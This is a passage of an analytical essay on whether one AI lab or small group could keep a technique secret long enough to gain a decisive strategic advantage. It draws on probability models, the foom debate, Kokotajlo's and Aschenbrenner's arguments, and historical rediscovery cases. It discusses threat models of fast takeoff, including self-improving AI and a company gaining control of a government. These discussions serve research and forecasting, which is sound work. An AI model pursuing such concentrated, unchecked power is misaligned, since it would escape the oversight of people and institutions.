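Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But the long tail matters a lot for a lab with a secret. Suppose half of all techniques have six expected rival finders each and the other half have none. The average is three, but the chance that no rival finds a randomly chosen technique is about 50%, compared with 5% if every technique had three. An average taken from famous cases can therefore hide many techniques that nobody else is close to.

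### How long a secret would last

The same reasoning can be used to estimate how long a secret would last. If rivals together rediscover a technique at a constant rate r per month, the chance that it is still secret after t months is e^(−rt), and it stays secret for 1/r months on average. Five rivals who would each take 20 months on average have a combined rate of 5/20, or 0.25 a month, so the secret lasts four months on average. Half of such secrets would be rediscovered within 2.8 months, and 5% would last a year.

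Even so, a holder that needed just three months to secure a lasting advantage would have a 47% chance of keeping the technique hidden that long. If it needed two years, the chance would be about one in 400. The argument from rediscovery is therefore much stronger against a slow takeover than a fast one.

The 20 months are an assumption, and historical rates of rediscovery are far lower. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance of rediscovery each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years. At 10% a year, his illustrative rate for an important idea, that chance is still 12%, and the average wait is nine or ten years. The five rivals in the example together work nearly thirty times as fast as this 10% rate implies. A much higher rate is plausible for frontier labs, because they have many researchers working towards the same goals and can test ideas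 quickly on small models. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their cryptographic findings separately in 2026. But nobody has measured the rate for techniques that labs keep secret.

The rate at which rivals find a secret technique probably isn't constant either. It rises when chips get cheaper, when a public paper supplies a missing piece, or when rivals can tell from the holder's results that there is something to find. It falls if rivals give up or the field moves on to other methods. Some techniques are also harder to find than others. If half of all secrets last four months on average and the other half last 40, about 94% of those that survive a year are of the harder kind, so a secret that has already lasted a year would probably last much longer.

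Rivals' chances of finding the technique are also correlated, because labs that read the same papers and hire from the same places may miss the same ideas. If all five rivals would find the technique at the same moment, they count as one rival, and the secret's average lifetime goes back up to 20 months.

Groups that are cut off from each other start to work on different things. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike every year. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that American mathematicians had barely touched. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. AI labs are much less isolated,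 since they share a public literature and their staff change jobs. But if they publish less and less, they may also work on increasingly different things and rediscover each other's techniques more slowly.

### What a group loses by not sharing

Hanson's *Shared AI Wins* (2008) argues that new technologies begin in many styles and then converge on a standard one. Competitors make small improvements to that standard and can use each other's work, while those who stick with an unusual design fall behind. "Loners who start all over from scratch" rarely beat groups that share. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ too much for such sharing to work well.

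Events have mostly supported Hanson on this point. Nearly all language models now use some form of the transformer, so companies can adopt techniques that outsiders developed, such as Muon. He was less accurate about where AI would get its knowledge. He had hopes for Cyc, a project to supply AI with a large body of ready-made knowledge, and called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could be enough for human-level intelligence. Language models learn mainly from raw text, but because people wrote that text, the models still inherit a great deal of human knowledge, as Hanson had said any AI would need to.

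The argument's weak point is that a lab can keep its own results secret and still use everyone else's published work. Such a lab loses little, at least while others keep publishing, whereas one that ignores outside work will fall behind. Hanson expected leaks and shared sources to limit the resulting inequality, and he suggested that developers who feared a rival's success could exchange shares or information.

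If progress consists of small contributions, even a lab that used others' published work and published nothing itself would not get far ahead. Suppose it produces a tenth of the field's progress in technique and its improvements stay secret for four months on average. At any time, its rivals lack about four months' worth of the lab's improvements, which is 0.4 months of the field's progress, or 12 days. More generally, the lead is the lab's share of progress multiplied by the average time its improvements stay secret. A lab that produced half of all progress and kept each improvement secret for a year would be six months ahead, before allowing for any secrets its rivals had.

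A single technique worth a tenfold gain would be different, especially if extra compute could not make up for it. Rivals would then have to find the technique and train a model with it. With five rivals as quick as those in the example, that would take four months on average, plus training time. At the rates Clancy reports for ordinary research, it could take decades.

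## The view that one group could hold a decisive secret

Several writers on AI expect a single technique to be worth years of progress. If they are right, the argument from many small contributions no longer applies. For one group to win with such a technique, it must be compact enough to keep secret, and other researchers must be working on something else. The group's early lead must hold or grow until its advantage is permanent, and the group must have good reason to stay silent until then.

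The classic version of this view is Yudkowsky's side of the AI-Foom debate, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes summarises in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In this scenario, a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking) in days, weeks or perhaps months. The team needs very little compute because the AI improves itself. Later writers kept the conclusion that one group could get far ahead, but they disagree about what the secret would be.

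### What a small secret could be worth

Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government to help protect AI companies from Chinese espionage, so he had a reason to stress how valuable the secrets were, but he also runs a lab that holds some of them and is in a position to know their value.

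The lead a secret gives depends on the share of the training cost it saves, more than on the dollar amount. At the same event, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that the cost of producing a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, saving $100 million on a $1 billion training run cuts the cost by 10%, equal to about four weeks of ordinary progress. Saving the same amount on a $200 million run halves the cost, equal to six months of progress. A lab with twelve separate secrets that each saved 10% would be about eleven months ahead.

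Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had such a stack in mind in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that better techniques brought a gain of about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. If American labs could protect their secrets, he thought, these might be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, which is two to four years of progress at that rate. By comparison, he guessed that US controls on chip exports raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold. He also thought the training methods of the time would soon run out of data. He expected the labs to find a successor, and believed a rival without it would be stuck however many chips it had.

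The lead would last two to four years only if rivals caught up no faster than techniques improve at the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. Its central guess for the coming year is 20-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, a rival would close a tenfold gap in nine months and a hundredfold gap in eighteen, without extra chips. At 2-fold, even the tenfold gap would take more than three years. Some of this catching up probably comes from studying what the leaders publish and sell, so rivals might catch up more slowly with a leader that did neither.

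Byrnes doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence. He thinks someone will instead find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm similar to the one in the human brain. He guesses that a human-level version could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two calendar years.

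His main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, and nobody knows how it works. Its design has to fit in the genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any modification to that design. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky made the related argument that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities, since fairly few genetic changes separate chimpanzees from humans.

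This shows that a learning algorithm much better than today's is possible, but not that it is short. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, enough for a design far longer than a few lines of code. Byrnes acknowledges that the estimates of compute and person-years are guesses.

| | Stack of efficiency gains (Aschenbrenner) | New approach (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely holder | A large lab | A small group with a few chips |
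| Why rivals lack it | The lab conceals it | Most of them are working on language models |
| Could rivals use more compute instead? | Mostly, if they had 10 to 100 times as much | No |
| What happens if it leaks | A few large rivals catch up | Tens of thousands of groups could build it |

Evidence of savings inside a large lab is hardly evidence that a small group could overtake that lab with a graphics card, and Amodei's remark concerns only the savings.

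### Where nobody is looking

Yudkowsky borrows the term "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for something that people could find out but few have noticed. Yudkowsky argued that AI can advance as smoothly as Christiano expects only if there is no such secret about how to build it, so that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He thought most of the history of technology was different, because advances often came from areas with too little investment for anyone to duplicate the work. In the Wright brothers' day, people spent enormous sums on transport but very little on aeroplanes like theirs.

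He gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a recent example. Companies were investing billions in software, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's chips was trying to build a system like it. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large lab enters a field where the best earlier programs came from individual programmers, and that this one amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected so much money to go into advanced AI that the easy gains would be gone. The two struggled to agree on a bet because they expected much the same things in the near term. Ordinary progress so far is therefore weak evidence for either view.

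In terms of the Poisson model, Yudkowsky claims that the expected number of rival finders can be close to zero for the technique that matters, even when thousands of people work in the field. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook such inventions where a lot of money can be made. His examples of inventions that could have come years earlier are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

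These examples show that people can overlook a valuable idea, but most of the ideas would have been useless as secrets. Only the nuclear chain reaction became a military secret. Anyone who sees a suitcase with wheels can copy it, and Bitcoin's inventor published the design.

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to argue that a problem can go unsolved for a long time despite a large reward and may still turn out to have an elegant answer. He expects people to find the new learning algorithm, using language models only as ordinary research tools, like search engines. But if AI can find it, several labs with similar models might do so at about the same time.

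### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far above it. He describes takeoff speed as the effort put into improving the AI divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that the models will be hard to improve, but that AI will supply a huge amount of research effort.

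Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next, and that a takeoff multiplies ability by about a thousand, or ten doublings.

If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before its rival can begin, and is by then about a thousand times as capable. The rival cannot respond unless it steals the leader's work or stops the leader by other means.

If the takeoff lasts five years, the rival starts six months in and spends the remaining 54 months close behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader finishes only twice as capable as its rival. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, the last six months contain nearly three doublings, and the leader finishes more than six times as capable.

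A long takeoff also gives rivals much more time to find the secret. In the earlier example with five quick rivals, a technique had a 47% chance of staying secret for three months, but that chance would fall to about one in three million over five years. A leader in a slow takeoff would need new secrets to replace the ones it lost.

The comparison assumes that both projects take the same time and that neither changes course. A leader worried about safety might use up its lead on testing, and a rival that learns what is possible might go faster than the leader did.

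### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoffs

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could get decisively ahead even in a slow takeoff. He put the chance at 30% or more, assuming the transition to advanced AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast.

He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should have the same effect as a 30-year lead.

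The project could use all the public discoveries and add its own secret ones, so it would always have more ideas than any rival without having to out-invent everyone else combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, since spies and companies would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also thought investors would support a project for years without profits, as DeepMind's parent company had done.

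In his example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months partway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

One commenter doubted that Germany in 1939, Kokotajlo's example, could have conquered the world of 1910, because its tanks would have run out of fuel. Others pointed out that a company 30 years ahead is much weaker than a country equally far ahead. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company gaining control of a government rather than fighting it, for example by using its technology to help it lobby.

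Kokotajlo raised the most serious objection himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps both projects, the gap in seconds shrinks.

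For example, suppose a leader has 100 more ideas than its rivals, who gain 100 a year, so it is a year ahead. The pace then rises tenfold. Over the next year everyone gains 1,000 public ideas, and the leader also gains 111 secret ones, because it makes a tenth of its new discoveries itself. It is now 211 ideas ahead, but at that pace its rivals could gain that many in two and a half months.

By Kokotajlo's standard, the leader would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead, which is 30 years' worth at the old pace. The table shows how long a group with a one-year lead would take to get that far ahead if none of its secrets leaked, no rival rediscovered them, and everyone else published everything.

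| Leader's share of all new ideas | Progress 10 times as fast | Progress 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | 6.8 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3.5 months |

Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. On these figures, such an advantage is plausible near the fast end of his range but much harder to gain near the slow end. The assumption about leaks is also generous. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security experts at major labs had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the labs.

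### Does a small idea work without scale?

A small group can use a compact idea only if the idea works on the few chips the group has. Most of the gains in language models seem to have needed many more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better techniques made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed major innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed, and found that together the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

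MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same research group, reports that most of the innovations the group tested give small savings that stay the same at any scale. It attributes most of the decade's gains to innovations that save more as compute increases.

A small test can hide how useful a technique is at scale. Suppose a new technique saves nothing at the scale of the test, but its advantage grows as the tenth root of compute. It makes training four times as efficient with a million times as much compute, and ten times as efficient with ten billion times as much. A group with one graphics card would probably abandon it. A large lab could discover the gain at scale and keep it secret, even if the technique itself had been published and rivals had dismissed it after trying it on small models.

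This makes a secret in a basement less plausible, but a secret inside a large lab more plausible. A lab secret is also more plausible if many of the secrets are not compact. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes much of the supposed progress in algorithms to better training data, although it relies on its author's experience rather than detailed evidence. Nobody can pass on a huge dataset in a conversation, so a lead that rests on data would be harder to leak and slower to copy than a few lines of code.

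Byrnes replies that all this concerns language models. In a note he added to his essay in July 2026, he attributes their long series of improvements to their dependence on data and compute, which he thinks a brain-like AI would not share. He points to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) for the full argument. Different learning algorithms respond differently to compute. For example, a 2020 comparison found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, follow different curves. Past gains in language models therefore neither rule out an algorithm that needs only one graphics card nor give any reason to expect one. The case for such an algorithm rests almost entirely on the example of the brain.

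### How strong would the first version be?

A technique that eventually becomes powerful might be weak when it first works, which would give rivals time to notice it and catch up. Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions come first depends on this. Yudkowsky answered that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the final system's effect.

Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons causes the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons falls to about 0.005% of its original size if the factor is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. The designs of the two reactors would look almost identical. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold only hours or months after an earlier version that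 was nearly as good.

The builders of the first reactor knew the threshold was coming because they measured the neutron multiplication factor as they added material, but outsiders didn't know because the project was secret. A lab near such a threshold in AI might also know it was coming while outsiders did not. Christiano expected the approach to take longer and be easier to see. He thought AI would first double the speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

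Byrnes gives a separate reason why a first version might be strong. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so he expects it would do nothing impressive for a long time. By the time it could do useful intellectual work that language models can't, most of the hard work would be done. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more.

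He challenges critics to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI impress people but keep it below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years. One candidate is compute. A critic who commented on his essay expected a slower takeoff and thought compute would probably drive progress under a new approach too. Another candidate is slow feedback. AlphaZero could play millions of games and get each result immediately, but an AI learning to run a company may have to wait months to see whether a decision worked.

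Byrnes expects researchers with small experimental models to do much of the work, and to post their results on arXiv and GitHub, before anyone takes it seriously. If he is right, the group that finished first might have only the last piece to keep secret, and its lead would last only until somebody else found that piece.

### Staying silent while using the advance

A group that hides a technique usually wants to use it, and rivals who see a much better product can infer that there is something to find. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is quantitative trading firms, which trade on their secrets every day. People at these firms told him they could give away their firm's entire advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep that advantage. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access to the most important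 secrets at the time.

A trading firm can keep its methods secret and its customers few, but a lab may sell its model to millions of people, who can all see how good it is.

A common objection to Kokotajlo's argument was that a lab would lose revenue by holding its model back. Companies that sell their technology can reinvest the money, and in a fast-growing economy even a rich investor might soon be unable to match them. Kokotajlo replied that investors or governments could cover the gap for a few years. One commenter suggested it would be easier to sell access to the AI and keep the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. That seems the best option for a large lab, though it would reveal that the advance exists.

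A group like the one Byrnes imagines would need few chips, so it would not have to raise much money and would have less need to sell anything. Its engineers could work on improving the AI instead of turning it into a product. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive before its makers have finished testing, without any public release. Yudkowsky added that regulation can delay sales for years in any case. A company that could build a true self-driving car might still be waiting for permission to sell it when its AI became far more powerful.

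Concern about safety could also keep a group quiet. Byrnes argues that if the method became public, many groups could build the same AI and nobody would have time to make it safe. But if the group told nobody, outside researchers could not assess the danger or help with it. He sees no good solution. Kokotajlo has since come to favour openness, at least between governments. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he co-wrote and discussed with Lawfare, envisions the United States and China being highly transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

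## The view that the decisive parts are already published

Byrnes expects researchers to publish most of the work on a brain-like AI before many people take it seriously. Something similar could happen with any large advance. If its parts are already published, a group could get far ahead by picking the right ones and making them work together, without making a discovery of its own.

One commenter on an AI forum thought that labs had always gained their leads by building on published techniques. The commenter could not recall a lab whose lead rested on an entirely secret algorithm, and gave the example of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Many people wondered how it worked, although published diffusion models could already make good images. This fits DALL-E 2, from 2022. The first DALL-E, from 2021, used a transformer, which was also a public technique. However, the commenter would not have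 known about an algorithm that was still secret.

### Carmack's reading list

John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, runs a small company that is trying to build artificial general intelligence. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, a 2023 interview, he said that when he was learning the field, he asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list and got about 40 papers. Sutskever told him that if he really learned them all, he would know "90% of what matters today".

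Carmack concluded that recent progress came from a handful of fairly simple ideas, and that perhaps "a half-dozen more insights" were missing. He expected the program for general AI to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He pointed out that the core of GPT-3 was only thousands of lines. He also estimated that about 40 megabytes of human DNA specify the brain. That much space could hold roughly a million lines of code, so the DNA estimate supports his figure only if evolution used the space very wastefully, as he thinks it did.

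He was looking for some of the missing insights in published work, though he did not say that all of them were there. He was following up papers from the previous year that he thought would be more useful to him than to their authors. He was also interested in work from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s that may have failed only because computers were too slow, and he was trying to connect fields that were seldom combined. He thought the big labs suffered from "groupthink" because their researchers had similar backgrounds. He noted that Google and Facebook each released an image generator within a couple of months of OpenAI's.

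Carmack put the chance of clear signs of general AI by 2030 at about 60%, and the chance that he would build it himself at a couple of percent. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a later talk in which he was still working on what he considers fundamental unsolved problems, using a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a joystick. He is still within his own timetable, but finding the missing parts is evidently much harder than reading about those already published.

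Forty papers form only 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Every large lab knows those papers, so somebody has probably tried the obvious combinations. A missing part is more likely to be in a paper that few people remember, which makes the search far larger.

### AlexNet and the transformer, part by part

Two of the most important advances in machine learning, AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017, consisted mostly of parts that were already published. AlexNet's contest win convinced much of the field to switch to neural networks.

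| Advance | Part | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolution, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image | 1980s |
| AlexNet | Training by backpropagation | 1980s |
| AlexNet | Running neural networks on graphics cards | Mid-2000s |
| AlexNet | ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled images | 2009 |
| AlexNet | Rectified linear units, a simple function that speeds up training | 2010, in this use |
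| AlexNet | Dropout, which switches off random units so that the network memorises less | July 2012, from the same group |
| Transformer | Attention, which lets a network look directly at any word in a text | 2014–15 |
| Transformer | The Adam optimizer | 2014 |
| Transformer | Residual connections, which let signals skip layers | 2015 |
| Transformer | Layer normalisation, which keeps signals at a similar size | 2016 |

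*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters trained on about 1.3 million images. It was new mainly in its size and in its very fast code, which split the training between two gaming graphics cards. Training took less than a week, so cost would not have stopped other groups. At least one rival was close, since a Swiss team had won smaller contests in 2011 with similar networks on graphics cards.

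Before the transformer, most translation systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The network's state after each word depends on its state after the previous one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a sentence of n words therefore takes n steps in a row, however many chips are available. Researchers had added attention to these networks to help them remember earlier words. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), they then spent about two years mostly modifying attention or applying it to new tasks.

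*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Its model marks each word with its position and compares all pairs of words at once. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, but chips can do them in parallel. On English-to-German translation, the model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. It beat every earlier system by more than two points and took much less time to train. A rival was again close, as researchers at Facebook had published a translation system a month earlier that used convolution instead of recurrence.

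Someone looking for new combinations might never have thought of removing a part. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, question the popular belief that searching efficiently through combinations of existing knowledge will automate discovery. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, a study of patents, recombination can even get in the way when a breakthrough depends on working deeply in one area until an anomaly appears.

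Hindsight is a bigger problem for this kind of evidence. Almost any advance or failure looks like a combination of published parts once somebody has made it. If a system has six parts and the literature offers ten options for each, there are a million possible systems. AlexNet's parts were all public by the summer of 2012, but so were those of many networks that would have worked badly. The claim that the decisive parts are already published is only interesting if somebody could pick them out before the advance is made.

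### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, did pick out such a combination beforehand. In 1986 he introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", which works as follows:

1. One group of papers shows that A affects B.
2. Another group of papers shows that B affects C.
3. Nobody reads both groups, so nobody asks whether A affects C.

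Swanson used citations to check the third step. If the two groups of papers never cite each other, and no other paper cites both, then probably nobody has considered them together.

Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. Some papers showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's had abnormally viscous blood. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil and blood with 34 on similar blood changes and Raynaud's, and found that citations did not connect the two groups. He had already suggested in a medical journal that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

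Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah then ran a clinical trial with 32 patients. Some took fish-oil capsules and others took olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew which. The researchers cooled the patients' fingers and timed how long it took for blood flow to stop. They reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease benefited. Among them, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

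In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented the trial as support for his method. It is fairly good support because he had published his prediction first, but the trial was small and the benefit limited. The three researchers also gave their own reason for trying fish oil, that its fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a restricted blood supply, so they may have had the idea without Swanson. If so, he found it only slightly before the specialists did.

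Swanson and Smalheiser's *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) reviews ten years of this work, in which they found seven such cases, a low yield from a database of eight million records. One case connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect links, and more than twelve research groups later reported evidence for the connection. Their software listed words that appeared in the titles of both groups of papers, but an expert had to judge which ones were meaningful.

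Machine learning researchers can test a connection much faster than doctors can. But they also need to test more, since two techniques that each help may be no better together than either is alone. For example, if two methods each cut training costs by 30% by removing the same waste, using both still saves only 30%.

### Choosing among billions of pairs

Swanson and Smalheiser warned that the number of possible connections between papers grows much faster than the number of papers. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on the same fact. In his model, people make new ideas by combining old ones, and each successful idea can then be used in further combinations.

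With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, gives an example in which 1% of pairs are useful. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield 61 more. Growth looks unremarkable at first, but there are 1.6 million untried pairs after five rounds and 153 million after six.

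At that point nobody can afford to test every pair. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economic output of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests. Let U be the number of untried pairs, K the number of tests a group can afford, and p the share of tested pairs that turn out useful. The number of new ideas per round is p times the smaller of U and K. Once U is larger than K, more papers don't increase this number, and a group can only improve its results by paying for more tests or choosing better ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

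Machine learning passed that point long ago. The 136,823 computer science papers that arXiv received in 2025 form about 9.4 billion pairs. A person who spent two minutes on each pair would need about 156,000 working years. If each test took one chip an hour, testing every pair within a year would require more than a million chips, and testing every set of three papers would require nearly 50 billion. These figures exclude the older papers that interest Carmack.

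Most pairs of papers are not worth considering, such as one on truck maintenance and one on four-bit arithmetic. If a good reader could rule out all but one pair in a million, about 9,400 would be left, and a large lab could test that many on small models. But a small test can miss a technique that only helps at scale, and no lab can afford thousands of full-sized training runs. The lab that is best at ruling out pairs without losing the valuable ones therefore has an advantage, even over rivals with the same papers and the same number of chips.

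Good combinations may also get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones developed a version of Weitzman's model in which some ideas are better than others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with combinations whose quality follows a bell curve. On average, it takes two tries to beat a technique of average quality, about six to beat one that is one standard deviation above average, and more than three million to beat one that is five standard deviations above. Progress in the model stays steady only because people can sort through the possibilities without using any resources and then develop only the promising ones.

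### Can software predict the right combinations?

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, tried to predict which ideas AI researchers would combine next. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 arXiv papers from 1992 to 2020, and counted two concepts as linked if they appeared together in a title or abstract. Fewer than 1% of all possible pairs were linked.

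The task was to rank ten million pairs that were unlinked in a past year by how likely researchers were to link them by 2021. The team compared ten methods, several of them from a public competition. It scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random pair that researchers later linked above a random pair that they did not. Guessing would give 50%. The best methods reached 93%, and more than 99.5% for pairs that at least three papers later linked.

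That is less useful than it seems. Researchers linked only 1–3% of the pairs. If the share was 2%, about 9.8 million pairs stayed unlinked, and at 93% a linked pair would on average rank below nearly 700,000 of them. The concepts were also crude, with "real world" and "experimental result" among the most connected. A method that only added up how many links the two concepts already had outperformed some of the learning-based ones. The software seems to have learned mostly that popular topics get combined with other popular topics. Rivals can see that too, so such combinations are unlikely to give anyone much of a lead.

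Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link does not show that it will matter. Gu and Krenn (2024) took up that problem for optics and quantum physics in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, using 21 million papers. They trained a neural network to predict which unlinked pairs would attract many citations within three years, and it scored above 90% on most versions of the task. But a pair that nobody studies gets no citations, so a program can do well just by predicting what people will study. A harder test included only pairs that researchers later linked, and the network had to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Its score fell to about 67% on the later years.

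Gu and Krenn ranked about 694 million pairs of concepts that nobody had yet studied together. The top suggestion was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

Both studies relied on counts of words and citations. Current AI systems can read the papers and run some of the tests, so they may be much better at choosing.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Someone who makes the right choice still has only a design, and has to make it work. In 1964 the US government's nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how far a small group could get in designing a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. It gave the task to two young physicists, and a third joined later. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory isolated them from its experts. They could communicate with the supervising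 committee only in writing, in case somebody gave something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. A senior colleague later told them that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb. They thought they had two advantages over the far more experienced scientists of the Manhattan Project. They could read a great deal of research published since 1945, and they knew that a bomb was possible.

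The historian Alex Wellerstein is not convinced that the design would have worked. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation. In the sentences that remain, the reviewers write that their calculations disagreed with the physicists' and that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. The National Security Archive's later collection includes official descriptions of the experiment as a success, but not the calculations behind them. So the experiment shows that three capable people could make substantial progress toward a working design from open sources, but the public evidence does not establish that they produced one.

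They also never had to build anything. The laboratory estimated that a country would need several hundred staff and a plant costing about $60 million to make the nuclear material. For an AI lab, the equivalent is the compute for a large training run, which few groups can afford.

James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report on the experiment, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the three who did were in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs. He also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The same is true in machine learning, as with Muon and QK-clip, and much of a lab's lead may come from the few people who know the right settings.

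Tacit knowledge therefore weakens the claim that published papers are enough. It also makes it easier for a lab to keep a combination of published methods to itself, because a rival that learns which papers the lab used may still take months to reproduce the result.

### How public parts can make a secret

The censors who reviewed the Livermore records removed the list of published sources that the physicists had used. Every item on it was available in libraries, but other countries could have learned from the selection where to look. Similarly, American courts have long accepted that a combination of publicly known parts can be a trade secret.

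Such a secret can be as short as a ten-digit number, which is enough to identify any one of the 9.4 billion pairs of papers from 2025. Somebody without the number has to search all the pairs, but somebody who overhears it can start work the same afternoon, without stealing code or copying a dataset. Partial leaks also help a lot. If a rival learns one of the two papers, perhaps because a lab hires its author, the number of candidates falls from 9.4 billion to 136,822.

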